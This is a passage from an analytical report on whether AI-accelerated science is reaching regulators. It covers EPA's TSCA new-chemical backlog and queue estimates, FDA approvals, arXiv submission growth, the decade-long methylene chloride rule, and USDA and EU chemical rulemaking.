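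The formula measures how long one project takes and leaves out the quality of what enters each stage. Suppose one in ten drugs that start human trials is approved. If AI raised this to two in ten by choosing better molecules, the number of new medicines would double even if no trial ran faster. That could be a larger benefit than the time saved in discovery, but it will take years to confirm because few drugs from generative AI have been through late trials. Past experience is discouraging, as Tomašev and colleagues note that the inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years despite steady improvements in computer-aided design and automated testing of molecules.

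Better choices could also help earlier in the process. Annalisa Pawlosky, a Google scientist who works on Co-Scientist, told Buntz (2025), in *Google on how AI will extend researchers*, that the constraint was beginning to shift from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests that AI systems should weigh the cost of each test or simulation against how much it would reduce uncertainty. A simulation that rules out a whole line of research can be worth running even if the result is dull. If AI chooses well, a growing list of untested hypotheses is less worrying, because many of them aren't worth testing.

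Simulation can replace some experiments entirely, but it works better as a filter than as a final test. As Tomašev and colleagues explain, simulations simplify the real world, and AI systems are good at finding solutions that exploit the simplifications. For instance, a molecule might score well because the program models water badly, and then fail in a test tube. Records of past patients can show that people who took a drug lived longer, but researchers still have to run an experiment to find out whether the drug was the reason.

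### Where things stand at the end of 2026

AI has sped up discovery most where a computer can do the whole job. It now finishes some kinds of analysis, literature review and protein design ten or more times as fast as specialists did. The preclinical part of drug discovery, which includes making and testing molecules, has become perhaps two to four times as fast at companies that have reorganised their work around AI. The gain for the ordinary scientist so far is probably well below twofold. Robots have increased the number of experiments a laboratory can run much more than they have shortened the time from question to answer.

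Finished products show little sign yet of a comparable change. Ginkgo's reaction mix is on sale, but rentosertib is at least three years from approval, and GNoME's hundreds of thousands of crystals have not led to a similar surge of new materials. This is partly because development takes time. A drug that a company began designing with the much stronger AI of 2026 could hardly have reached pharmacies by now, so the absence of such drugs is weak evidence about what AI will do in the 2030s.

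In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. At an event on June 30, 2026, he said he did not expect this effect within the next two years and that it might be a decade away, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

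## Whether faster discovery reaches the reviewers

If AI were already sending regulators many more new substances, application records should show it. For industrial chemicals, the most useful records come from EPA, which publishes how many notices it receives and how many reviews it finishes. Companies filed fewer than half as many notices in fiscal 2024 as in fiscal 2017. The backlog grew anyway, mainly because EPA finished fewer reviews than it started for several years.

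### Filings and decisions since 2016

EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* counts premanufacture notices together with two rarer kinds of notice, one for significant new uses of a chemical and one for engineered microbes. Premanufacture notices made up 167 of the 192 filings in fiscal 2024. Each fiscal year begins on October 1 of the previous calendar year. The table's last column is the running total of notices received minus reviews completed.

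| Fiscal year | Notices received | Reviews completed | Open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 (from June 22) | 493 | 35 | 458 |
| 2017 | 450 | 485 | 423 |
| 2018 | 413 | 262 | 574 |
| 2019 | 202 | 402 | 374 |
| 2020 | 194 | 319 | 249 |
| 2021 | 237 | 184 | 302 |
| 2022 | 229 | 147 | 384 |
| 2023 | 200 | 145 | 439 |
| 2024 | 192 | 216 | 415 |
| 2025 (to April 1) | 84 | 72 | 427 |

The first row includes cases that EPA already had when Congress amended TSCA on June 22, 2016. From then until April 2025, the agency received 2,694 notices and completed 2,267 reviews, which leaves the 427 open cases it reported. About a fifth of the completed reviews ended because the company withdrew its notice.

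The number of open cases rose twice. The first rise ended in September 2018 at 574, after a year when companies still filed more than 400 notices. Filings then halved, EPA worked faster, and the number of open cases fell to 249. It climbed back to 439 in the next three years. Companies filed an average of 222 notices a year over those years, only slightly more than in the two years before, but completed reviews fell from 319 in 2020 to 145 in 2023. Most of the second rise therefore came from slower decisions. Completing 174 fewer reviews a year adds almost as many open cases as doubling filings would.

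Stricter decisions may explain part of the slowdown. In fiscal 2019 and 2020, EPA let 62% of the chemicals it finished reviewing go to market without restrictions. From 2021 to 2023, the share was 28%. Restricting a chemical takes longer because officials have to draft an order and the company usually has to sign it. But strictness can't be the whole explanation, because EPA completed 485 reviews in 2017 while clearing only 80 chemicals without restrictions.

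Faster biology might show up first in notices for engineered microbes. Companies filed 21 of these notices in 2017, 32 in 2021, 8 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. The numbers are small and show no clear trend.

The most recent counts don't suggest a surge in filings either. EPA again had 427 open cases on August 1, 2025. By May 28, 2026, it had 453, according to *The TSCA Backlog* (2026), a web page from the American Chemistry Council, the main trade association of US chemical makers. If filings had doubled while EPA kept to its 2024 pace, the backlog would have grown by about 140 cases in those ten months instead of 26. Filings and decisions could both have surged and cancelled each other out, but nobody has reported a surge in decisions.

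### The amendment that multiplied the work

Before 2016, EPA made a formal risk finding on about 20% of new chemicals. It "dropped" the other 80% from further review and let them go to market. The amended law requires a finding on every notice, which EPA says increased its workload roughly fivefold.

The figure compares findings per notice, so it leaves out the work EPA already did to screen the chemicals it dropped. It also doesn't account for the fall in filings. If companies filed about 450 notices a year before the amendment, as they did in 2017, EPA would have made about 90 findings a year under the old law. In 2024 it had to make 192 to keep up, about twice as many. The fall in filings has offset a good part of the increase in findings per notice, though each finding may also take more work than it used to.

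Before the 2016 amendments, the law had a simpler way of preventing a backlog. A company could start manufacturing after 90 days, whether or not EPA had reached a conclusion, according to *Myths and Facts on the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group that defends the amendments. Few companies waited long, but people were exposed to chemicals that no official had fully assessed. Congress closed that gap with the amendments, but reviews now cause delays.

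Congress therefore caused the largest known jump in EPA's workload, which would have happened even if chemists had not made discoveries any faster.

### Why companies file fewer notices

The American Chemistry Council blames the decline in submissions on the amended law and the uncertainty it created about review times, and says submissions fell most steeply in fiscal 2017. EPA's counts show the big drop later, from 413 notices in 2018 to 202 in 2019. EPA's table covers only part of 2016, so it may miss an earlier fall, but the amendments had been in force for more than two years by the time filings halved.

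A new fee fits the timing better. In October 2018, the first month of fiscal 2019, EPA set a fee of $16,000 for a new-chemical notice, with a large discount for small businesses. It raised the fee to $37,000 in February 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fees to Administer Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026), EPA acknowledges that higher fees generally go with fewer notices. The 2024 increase had a much weaker effect, if any. Companies filed 200 notices in 2023 and 192 in 2024. Perhaps the 2018 fee had already deterred companies from filing for chemicals they might never sell.

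Slow reviews discourage filing as well. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed 19 manufacturers that had filed notices between October 2021 and April 2024. In GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025), 16 of them reported delays. Eleven said the process had harmed relations with customers, and six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. GAO chose the companies at random but warned that 19 were too few to represent the whole industry. It did not check some of their claims, such as those about financial losses.

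In an August 2026 survey by SOCMA (2026), a trade association for specialty chemical makers, 70% of respondents said they had cancelled projects because of regulatory delays. SOCMA published the result while lobbying Congress to change the law, and companies with a grievance are more likely to answer such a survey. Still, a wait of a year or more very likely has some effect on what companies choose to develop.

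The low number of filings is therefore weak evidence that chemists have few new products to offer, because EPA's delays may deter some companies from filing. If EPA cut those delays, companies might file more notices, which would lengthen the wait again and undo part of the improvement. An AI-driven increase in useful molecules could also fail to show up in the number of filings while companies thought a notice was not worth the wait.

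EPA also counts the reports companies file when they start making or importing a chemical after review. It received 289 in 2017 and 124 in 2024, a drop of more than half while AI was improving rapidly. This is probably the closest available count of new industrial chemicals entering American commerce, although it leaves out those made under exemptions.

### How long the wait is

Little's law gives an estimate of the average wait in a steady state, when EPA decides as many cases as it receives. Suppose that both figures are 192 a year, the number of notices in 2024, and that 427 cases are open. Then

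average wait = 427 ÷ 192 = 2.2 years.

The formula can also estimate the number of open cases from the review time. EPA would have about 192 × 90 ÷ 365 = 47 open cases if every review took 90 days, and about 95 if every review took 180 days, the longest the law allows without the company's agreement.

EPA has not really been in a steady state. At its 2024 pace of 216 completed reviews, it would need two years to work through 427 cases, and at its 2023 pace it would need almost three. The average also combines notices that get through in months with others that have been stuck since before the pandemic.

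The next table starts from 427 open cases and shows what would happen over five years at different rates.

| Notices a year | Reviews completed a year | Change in open cases a year | Open after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 192 | 216 | −24 | 307 |
| 192 | 145 | +47 | 662 |
| 384 | 216 | +168 | 1,267 |
| 384 | 432 | −48 | 187 |

In the first row, the queue shrinks by 24 cases a year, so EPA would need about 16 years to reach the 47 open cases that a 90-day wait implies. If filings doubled and EPA worked no faster, the queue would keep growing, and a company that filed at the end of the fifth year would wait nearly six years if EPA took cases in order. In the last row, filings and completed reviews both double, and the queue shrinks twice as fast as in the first.

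New chemicals stay off the market until EPA decides, so a longer queue would endanger the public only indirectly. A queue of 1,267 cases would put heavy pressure on Congress and EPA to examine each chemical less closely, and EPA has a precedent for doing so because it once dropped 80% of its cases.

Several published figures make the wait look longer or shorter than it is. The American Chemistry Council reports that 416 of the 453 cases open in May 2026 were more than 90 days old and that 307 were more than a year old. It also gave the figure of 307 in January, so that number may be out of date. Not every case older than 90 days is legally overdue, because EPA can extend a review to 180 days, and Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews* notes that applicants often agree to more. The number of overdue cases is therefore smaller than 416, though probably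 still most of the queue. Other reports give a higher total because they include exemption requests. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 pending submissions of all kinds on June 1, 2026, down from 584 in January.

Companies filed 154 premanufacture notices with EPA in fiscal 2025, and most were still awaiting a decision when the year ended. EPA decided 18 of them that year, in less than six months on average. Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that specialises in chemical regulation, saw this as a promising sign, but the average was bound to be low because it included only notices filed and decided within the same twelve months.

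### Who is holding up the cases

Industry says that EPA is too slow, and GAO's audits support part of the complaint. EPA typically reached a decision within 90 days in less than 10% of the reviews it completed from 2017 through 2022. GAO also found that EPA's new chemicals division did not follow most of the 13 management practices that GAO recommends to federal agencies. For example, the division drafted a strategic plan in August 2024 without consulting anyone outside the agency or working out what staff and money each goal would need. EPA agreed to GAO's two recommendations for fixing these management problems.

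EDF argues that companies cause most of the delay themselves. It examined the 278 cases that had been held up for more than a year by April 2025 and classed every one of them as waiting for some action by industry:

- In 78 cases the company disputed EPA's assessment of the risk.
- In 75 cases the company had not signed an order.
- In 75 cases the company and EPA were negotiating the terms of an order.
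- In the other 50 cases EPA was waiting for the company to do something else.

Only the unsigned orders and the last group, 125 cases altogether, clearly depend on the company alone. In a dispute or negotiation, either the company or the agency may be the unreasonable one, depending on the chemical. EDF counts all 153 of these against industry, but a trade association could use the same data to count them against EPA.

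EPA's own breakdown lies between the two accounts. Of the 427 cases open on April 1, 2025, EPA listed 291, about two-thirds, as being with the agency and 136 as being with the companies. Of the cases with companies, 81 were waiting for a signature and 55 for more information. These figures cover a single day, so they don't show who was responsible for the time a case had already spent in review. A case listed as being with EPA may, for example, have already spent a year waiting for the company's data.

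Late data causes a lot of repeated work at EPA. Between October 2024 and March 2025, the agency completed 178 first assessments of notices and exemption requests and 80 "rework" assessments, which it carries out when new information or questions come in after the first. Rework made up nearly a third of the total. EDF estimates that it raised the agency's workload by 37% in 2025 and blames companies for leaving out basic facts, such as how many workers will handle a chemical.

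Companies reply that EPA does not explain clearly what it wants. Twelve of the 19 that GAO interviewed asked for better explanations of the process or its requirements, and one that makes microbes called the submission process "a mysterious black box". EPA's guidance on microbial filings dated from 1997. But 14 of the 19 had not requested the optional meeting in which EPA helps applicants prepare, mostly because they thought they already knew the process well enough. Better filings and clearer instructions would probably both help, without anyone having to do science faster.

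Politicians have a third explanation. According to The New Lede's *EPA official touts controversial TSCA reforms*, Douglas Troutman, who runs EPA's chemicals office, told an industry conference in 2026 that the backlog had grown steadily because the Biden administration "chose to focus their efforts in other places". Open cases rose from 249 to 415 between September 2020 and September 2024. But the highest total in EPA's figures, 574, dates from the first Trump administration, and the number has risen slowly again during the second.

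### Staff, money and fees

EPA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, has blamed a shortage of staff since at least 2023. National Law Review's *EPA's FY 2026 Top Management Challenges Include Meeting Statutory Requirements* (2026) reports that the inspector general found staffing in the chemicals office had still not kept pace with the fivefold increase in work. EPA as a whole has about 20% fewer employees than under President Biden, according to National Law Review's *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026).

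The new chemicals programme was partly shielded from these cuts. Bergeson & Campbell's *B&C's 2026 Forecast for U.S. Federal and International Chemical Regulatory Policy* (2026) describes an influx of scientists from EPA's research office while hiring was frozen. But every division of the toxics office lost its director, its deputy director or both during 2025, and several senior staff took early departure offers. The firm had not yet seen the pace improve. EPA completed 135 premanufacture notices in fiscal 2025, down from 165 the year before.

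More funding has not solved the problem so far. The Congressional Research Service reports that EPA gave its chemical risk programme an average of $59.7 million a year from fiscal 2016 to 2022, $82.8 million in each of the next two years and $96.4 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is about 60% above the 2016 to 2022 average, before adjusting for inflation. The programme also covers chemicals already in use, and these totals don't show how much went to new ones. New reviewers need training, and the Research Service cautions that extra funding may not speed up complex reviews.

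A small experiment in 2025 showed how fast EPA can work when it concentrates its staff. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a chemical a year can request a low-volume exemption, and EPA is supposed to decide on the request within 30 days. At the end of March, EPA had 79 of these requests waiting. It set up a dedicated team of risk assessors, who finished all 79 assessments in April and May.

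Other work seems to have slowed, most likely because the same people do both jobs. EPA completed 106 risk assessments for exemptions in those two months, up from 29 in February and March, while its assessments of full notices fell from 29 to 18. It completed only six full-notice assessments in June, then 21 in July, after the exemptions had been cleared. The team's success is good evidence that a determined agency can clear simple cases quickly, but weaker evidence that EPA could handle more cases of every kind at once.

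Fees from companies contribute little. EPA expected its 2018 rule to bring in $20 million a year, but it collected between $2.7 million and $5.5 million each year from 2019 to 2024 except 2021, when companies paid for a round of risk evaluations on existing chemicals. Its authority to charge fees will lapse on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it. According to National Law Review, a renewal is possible before the new Congress meets in January, but the broader changes to TSCA that both chambers have drafted are not expected.

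In an ordinary year a lapse would cost the programme around 5% of its budget. The loss would be larger in fiscal 2026, when EPA had forecast $26.2 million in fees from another round of risk evaluations. A lapse would also let companies file notices for free. If the 2018 fee discouraged companies from filing, EPA could end up with less money and more notices to review.

### Drug regulators

FDA has not seen a comparable surge in finished medicines. It approved 45 novel drugs in 2015 and 50 in 2024, according to its yearly lists, with a low of 22 in 2016 and a high of 59 in 2018. The average was 44 a year from 2015 to 2019 and 49 a year from 2020 to 2024. However, drugs are approved years after they are discovered.

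Drugs entering trials are an earlier sign. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 75 molecules from AI-focused biotechnology companies that had entered human trials since 2015. The average was fewer than ten a year, although most came late in the period. Thousands of drugs are in trials worldwide, so the AI-derived share was still very small at the end of 2023. It has probably grown since then, as rentosertib and other candidates have moved forward.

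The same study found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed the first phase of trials had succeeded, a higher rate than usual. In the second phase, where a drug first has to show that it works, four of ten had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. These numbers are too small to be conclusive. But if AI mainly improves the odds that a drug succeeds in trials, FDA could receive many more applications for approval even if the number of new trials stays the same.

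A larger figure sometimes quoted comes from FDA, which has said that its drug centre received more than 500 submissions with an AI component between 2016 and 2023. Many of these used AI for purposes other than designing drugs, such as choosing patients or analysing trial data, so this isn't a count of AI-designed drugs.

FDA is better able than EPA to handle a growing number of applications. A company that applies to sell a new drug pays more than $4 million, over a hundred times EPA's fee for a new chemical. In return, FDA commits to acting on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months of accepting them. If applications doubled, the fees from them would roughly double, and FDA could hire more reviewers, as it did in the 1990s. A sudden jump would still cause trouble while the new staff learned the job. In 2025 the government cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said that drug reviewers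 would keep theirs, but reviewers depended on many of the people who left.

### What happens when submitting is cheap

Submissions of scientific papers show how a review queue behaves when AI speeds up most of the work and little else slows it down. On the website arXiv, researchers can post papers for free before journals have reviewed them. Its moderators check that each submission is on topic and meets basic standards, a far lighter review than EPA's or FDA's.

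In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), arXiv announced that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From October 1, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, which it called a stopgap. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose anyway, to 42,152 in October. A limit on each person does little to reduce the total when the number of submitters keeps growing, or when most of them were already below the limit.

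Over roughly the same period, notices to EPA stayed flat or fell. AI can help write a paper in days, and the author loses nothing if the paper is dull. But a company with a new chemical has to show that it works and make it at a price customers will pay, then pay the fee, assemble its data and wait, perhaps for years. Each step removes candidates before a regulator sees them, so a tenfold increase in promising molecules could produce a much smaller increase in notices.

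If faster discovery begins to reach EPA, it will probably show up in requests for low-volume exemptions before full notices. These exemptions suit specialty chemicals for making computer chips and batteries, which companies often produce in small batches and for which AI-guided design could produce results early. Companies filed 395 requests in fiscal 2017, 234 in 2024 and 182 in the first ten months of 2025. Requests had not surged by then, but those counts end before the much stronger AI of 2026.

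## How long it takes to restrict a known hazard

EPA must decide on a new chemical before it can be sold, but a chemical already in use stays on sale until EPA restricts it. If EPA was slow to restrict chemicals before AI had much effect on chemistry, AI did not cause the delay, though it could make it worse. Methylene chloride, a solvent, is a useful test because people knew for decades that it was dangerous. Its fumes can kill quickly, and long exposure can damage the liver and cause cancer.

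### A decade on one solvent

EPA had assessed the use of methylene chloride in paint strippers before Congress amended TSCA in 2016. The amended law required the agency to start by evaluating ten chemicals, and in December 2016 EPA chose methylene chloride as one of them. The table breaks down the time from that choice to the court decision of September 15, 2026. Most of the dates come from EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Methylene Chloride*.

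| Step | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| EPA evaluates the risks | December 2016 to June 2020 | 42 |
| EPA revises its finding and drafts a rule | June 2020 to November 2022 | 29 |
| The White House and other agencies review the draft | November 2022 to May 2023 | 6 |
| EPA takes comments and issues the final rule | May 2023 to April 2024 | 11 |
| Opponents sue, and the court strikes the rule down | April 2024 to September 2026 | 29 |

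The whole process took nine years and nine months. Only the first step, EPA's evaluation of the solvent, was mainly scientific, and it took a little over a third of that time. EPA examined 53 uses and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk. According to GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), this was the only one of the first ten evaluations that EPA finished by the legal deadline.

The law then gave EPA one year to propose a rule and two years to finish it. EPA missed both deadlines by almost two years. A new administration took office in January 2021, and that July a court sent the evaluation back to EPA at the agency's own request (Federal Register, 2022). Officials wanted to judge the chemical as a whole instead of judging each use separately, and to stop assuming that workers always wore protective equipment. EPA's *Final Risk Evaluation for Methylene Chloride* explains that officials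 wanted the second change because workplace safety rules do not cover some workers and some employers break them.

Under the new policies, 52 of the 53 uses contributed to the unreasonable risk. According to Bergeson & Campbell, EPA did no new scientific analysis for this revision. The agency therefore spent much of 29 months adding five uses to a list of 47, although its staff were also drafting the rule. EPA officials told GAO that keeping the old evaluations would have protected people less and invited lawsuits. They may have been right about the lawsuits, but opponents also sued over the new version.

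The final rule banned all consumer uses and most industrial and commercial ones. It allowed 13 uses to continue under strict limits on how much of the vapour workers could breathe. EPA's *Methylene Chloride; Regulation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) estimated that the rule would cost about $37 million a year and bring about $25 million a year in benefits that the agency could price, such as fewer cancers and deaths. The agency could not price other benefits, such as less liver disease.

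The rule took effect in July 2024, so the public had some protection while the case was in court. EPA's narrower 2019 ban on methylene chloride in consumer paint strippers has lasted longer. Reuters' *2nd Circ. denies challenges to ban on deadly paint remover* reports that an appeals court rejected challenges from both industry and environmental groups. The industry group thought the ban reached too far into commercial sales, while the environmental groups wanted it to cover commercial users too.

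### What the court objected to

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in New Orleans, heard arguments in the case, *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*, in June 2025 and decided it 15 months later. The three judges rejected both policies that EPA had adopted in 2021. They held that TSCA requires a separate finding for each use, and that EPA must consider protective equipment when the evidence shows that workers wear it.

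The judges also thought EPA had treated almost any risk as unreasonable. Much of their argument concerned EPA's exposure limits, which were 2 parts per million over an eight-hour day and 16 over 15 minutes. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, allows 25 and 125. According to Mondaq's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's TSCA Risk Management Rule For Methylene Chloride*, the court complained that EPA had based the short-term limit on one study of twelve people. EPA had based the eight-hour limit on one study of rats and left out three studies of exposed people. The judges accepted that the human studies had weaknesses but thought EPA could not exclude them completely.

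Finally, the judges held that a near-total ban went further than necessary. TSCA forbids EPA to consider costs when it assesses a risk, but the judges thought EPA should give them heavy weight when it chooses a remedy. They also rejected every argument from the Sierra Club, an environmental group that wanted EPA to examine more fully the risks to people living near factories.

More science might have answered the complaint about the exposure limits, but it could not have settled whether TSCA allows one finding for a whole chemical, which depends on what Congress meant. EPA changed its mind on this question before the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025) reports that three weeks before the hearing, the agency, now under President Trump again, told the court it would no longer defend two of its positions.

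These reversals result partly from the delay. A rule that takes two years can begin and end under one president, but the methylene chloride rule passed through three administrations before the court ruled. EPA issued general procedures for risk evaluations in 2017, replaced them in 2024 and proposed a third version in 2025, according to Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026). Each change gives officials a reason to redo old work, which makes them less likely to finish before the next election.

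Mondaq expects EPA's reconsideration of methylene chloride to take several years. The court ruling could also delay other rules, since EPA used the same methods to assess several chemicals. National Law Review's *TSCA Upheaval* notes that the ruling binds judges in a pending case about perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, and may influence cases about two other chemicals.

### Whether rulemaking has ossified

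The law professor Thomas McGarity gave the best-known account of why rules take so long in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992). He argued that presidents, Congress and the courts had each added to the work an agency must do before issuing a rule. Presidents wanted analyses of costs and benefits, Congress wanted studies of the effects on small businesses, and judges had begun to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning. An official who can't predict which weakness a judge will find has good reason to try to fix them all. McGarity expected agencies to respond by attempting fewer rules, leaving old ones alone and relying on informal guidance.

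His evidence came mostly from histories of particular agencies. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, for example, had studied the federal auto-safety agency, which lost in court over its safety standards and then turned largely to ordering recalls.

In 1989, EPA banned most products containing asbestos under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but the Fifth Circuit threw out most of the ban in 1991 in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*. Latham & Watkins report that the decision led EPA to make restricting existing chemicals a low priority, and that this was one of the reasons Congress rewrote the law in 2016. EPA did not complete another asbestos ban until 2024, and opponents challenged that one in the Fifth Circuit too.

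Requirements for proof can slow an agency even before it knows whether a chemical is dangerous. In 2024 another appeals court threw out EPA orders that would have made seven companies test the long-term health effects of a solvent, 1,1,2-trichloroethane. TSCA requires "substantial evidence" to support a test order, according to E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*, so EPA needs a good deal of evidence before it can make a company produce more.

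Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, of the University of Wisconsin, tested the theory on large numbers of rules instead of selected cases. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) used rules from across the federal government between 1983 and 2006 to test whether extra procedures reduced the number of rules or lengthened the time from proposal to final rule. It found that agencies could generally still act, and in most cases in good time. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012) studied the Department of the Interior from 1950 to 1990, which includes years before many of the procedures existed, and found only mixed and fairly weak evidence of ossification.

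These studies are good evidence that procedure has not brought all rulemaking to a near halt, but they are less informative about dangerous chemicals. Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that few of Interior's rules were the expensive, contested kind that the theory mainly concerns. Most federal rules are routine, and a count of thousands of them would hardly change if EPA stopped restricting existing chemicals altogether, as it more or less did after 1991.

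The measured time also depends on the start and end points chosen. EPA took about a year to turn its proposed rule on methylene chloride into a final one, which was fairly quick by the Yackees' measure. The other eight years and ten months came before the proposal or after the final rule, so a study of the time between the two would not count them.

The two findings are compatible because agencies can issue ordinary rules at a reasonable pace and still take a decade over a ban that an industry fights. Industries tend to fight bans on hazardous chemicals with large markets, so the average time to issue a rule is a poor guide to how long those bans will take.

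### A rule that loosened controls

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) spent even longer trying to relax its rules on genetically engineered plants. Its original regulations, from 1987, applied to plants made with DNA from a plant pest, such as the bacterium many laboratories used to carry new genes into plant cells. USDA proposed a replacement in 2008 and withdrew it in 2015. It withdrew a second proposal in 2017, made a third in 2019 and issued a final rule in May 2020.

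The 2020 rule exempted plants with certain small genetic changes that a breeder could have produced by ordinary means. For other plants, it based the review mainly on the new trait and how that trait worked. Farm and environmental groups sued, and on December 2, 2024, a federal court in California struck the rule down. The judge thought that USDA had not adequately explained the exemptions in light of its own earlier findings. The older regulations came back into force, and the NSCEB staff papers criticised them in January 2026.

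Gene editing advanced faster than USDA's rules, but that explains little of the delay. When USDA made its first proposal in 2008, nobody had yet used CRISPR, which later made gene editing cheap and common. After 16 years of work, the department was still applying rules from 1987 to plants that no one could have made then. It had withdrawn two proposals and lost a lawsuit over a third, and slower progress in gene editing would not have prevented any of that.

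The delays also harmed different people. EPA's delay left workers breathing methylene chloride, while USDA's left developers of low-risk crops filing for reviews that the department itself no longer thought necessary.

### The chemicals and pesticides still waiting

Methylene chloride is one of the chemicals on which EPA has made the most progress. In 2022 the agency's inventory listed 86,631 chemicals, of which 42,039 were in active use. By June 2026 EPA had completed evaluations of about 22 chemicals, a little over two a year since the law changed. These were the first ten, half of a second batch of 20, and two that manufacturers had requested.

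EPA began work on the second batch of 20 chemicals in December 2019 and had at most three and a half years to finish. One of them is 1,2-dichloroethane, a raw material for vinyl plastic. EPA completed its evaluation in May 2026, almost three years late, and found an unreasonable risk to workers in 15 uses, according to Arnold & Porter's *The Chemical Compound* (2026). It still has to write a rule. By October 2026, EPA had published only draft evaluations for two other solvents in the batch (Bergeson, 2026, *EPA Releases Draft Risk Evaluations for trans-1,2-Dichloroethylene and 1,2-Dichloropropane*).

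Even if EPA met every deadline, it would need some 6,000 years to evaluate the active chemicals in the inventory. TSCA requires it to keep at least 20 evaluations going at once and gives it three years for each, which works out to about seven a year. The 6,000-year figure overstates the problem, because many chemicals in use probably don't need a three-year study and EPA is supposed to choose the most worrying ones first. But in 2014 it had a list of about 90 chemicals that it thought deserved a closer look, and at its actual pace those alone would take about 40 years.

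Restrictions are rarer than evaluations. Ten years after EPA chose the first ten chemicals, it has issued final rules on five of them:

- The Fifth Circuit struck down the rule on methylene chloride.
- Industry groups have challenged the ban on chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still import.
- EPA plans to amend its rules on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride.
- In October 2026, EPA proposed to give some companies until the end of 2027 to comply with parts of the rule on trichloroethylene, a solvent that causes cancer, as National Law Review reports.

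In mid-2026 EPA still had to finish rules on three more of the ten. It also had to propose rules for 14 chemicals, according to Beveridge & Diamond.

EPA officials told GAO that they missed deadlines mainly because they had too few staff. They also blamed lawsuits and the extra analyses that other laws and presidential orders require. In 2019, for instance, a court ruled that EPA could not ignore asbestos already installed in buildings, so EPA had to start a second evaluation to cover it.

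A separate law requires EPA to review each pesticide at least every 15 years. EPA had 799 of these reviews due by the end of September 2026, a deadline Congress had already extended by four years. In May 2026, EPA's inspector general reported that the agency was behind and that the backlog was delaying the reassessment of older pesticides, according to Bergeson & Campbell.

EPA finished some easy cases just in time. On September 28, 2026, it completed its review of 4-CPA, a chemical that stops mung beans from growing roots as they sprout, and found no risks that required action. But its review of glyphosate, a very widely used weedkiller, was still going on, and glyphosate stays on sale in the meantime. On September 22, EPA had announced an agreement with the health department to collect more evidence about glyphosate.

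### The same hazards in Europe

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, is also slow. It gives a national authority 12 months to examine a suspect substance and decide what further information it needs. Companies then have to produce that information, and officials have to go through a separate procedure to restrict the substance. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, estimated in *The Need for Speed* (2022) that controlling a harmful chemical usually takes about a decade.

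The time varies considerably from case to case. The EU's chemicals agency proposed limits on microplastics in products such as cosmetics in January 2019, and the European Commission adopted them in September 2023. That is much longer than the year between EPA's proposal and final rule on methylene chloride, but the European period includes a scientific review that EPA does before proposing a rule.

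Europe acted much earlier than the United States on methylene chloride in paint strippers. The European Commission proposed a ban in 2008, and the EU adopted it in 2009. It covered sales to consumers and most professional use, though member countries could let specially trained professionals continue. The United States did not ban consumer sales until 2019, and its 2024 rule extending the ban to most commercial users is no longer in force. Officials on both sides of the Atlantic had access to the same toxicology, so differences in law and politics probably explain most of the ten-year gap.

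### What faster science would add

Rulemaking and assessment were thus too slow for hazardous chemicals before AI had much effect. Slowing down chemistry would not have produced the methylene chloride rule any sooner, and might have delayed the search for safer solvents.

Faster science can still widen the gap by adding cases. Suppose toxicologists identify four chemicals a year that deserve an evaluation and EPA completes two, so the waiting list grows by two a year. If AI helps toxicologists find eight, the list grows by six. Some of the additional cases would be old chemicals that people had wrongly thought safe, which would lengthen the list without adding any new danger. Without AI, the list would still grow by two a year, and EPA would have to finish more than four evaluations a year to shrink it.

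More research could also make each case harder for EPA. The Fifth Circuit expects the agency to address contrary studies, and companies have an incentive to fund them. If AI makes research cheaper, EPA may have to address fifty studies on a solvent where it once had to address five. But a judge would find it harder to dismiss a large body of good evidence than one study of twelve people. Which effect is larger may depend on whether the new studies agree.

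## Hazards that reach no reviewer: control lists and gene synthesis

Methylene chloride was on EPA's list of chemicals to evaluate, but some hazards never come before a product regulator because nobody intends to sell them. In 1995 members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, killed 13 people by releasing sarin, a nerve agent they had made themselves, on the Tokyo subway.

Product review can miss accidents too. In 2007 cattle near Pirbright, in southern England, caught foot-and-mouth disease from a site where one laboratory studied the virus and others made vaccines. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably escaped through faulty drains. Reviewers of the vaccine would have checked whether it protected cattle, and probably wouldn't have found the leak. Product review also doesn't cover research that deliberately makes a virus more dangerous.

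Governments deal with these hazards mainly through rules on who may hold dangerous materials and how to handle them. Most of these rules cover only listed materials, so a hazard missing from the list can escape them as well.

### How control lists work

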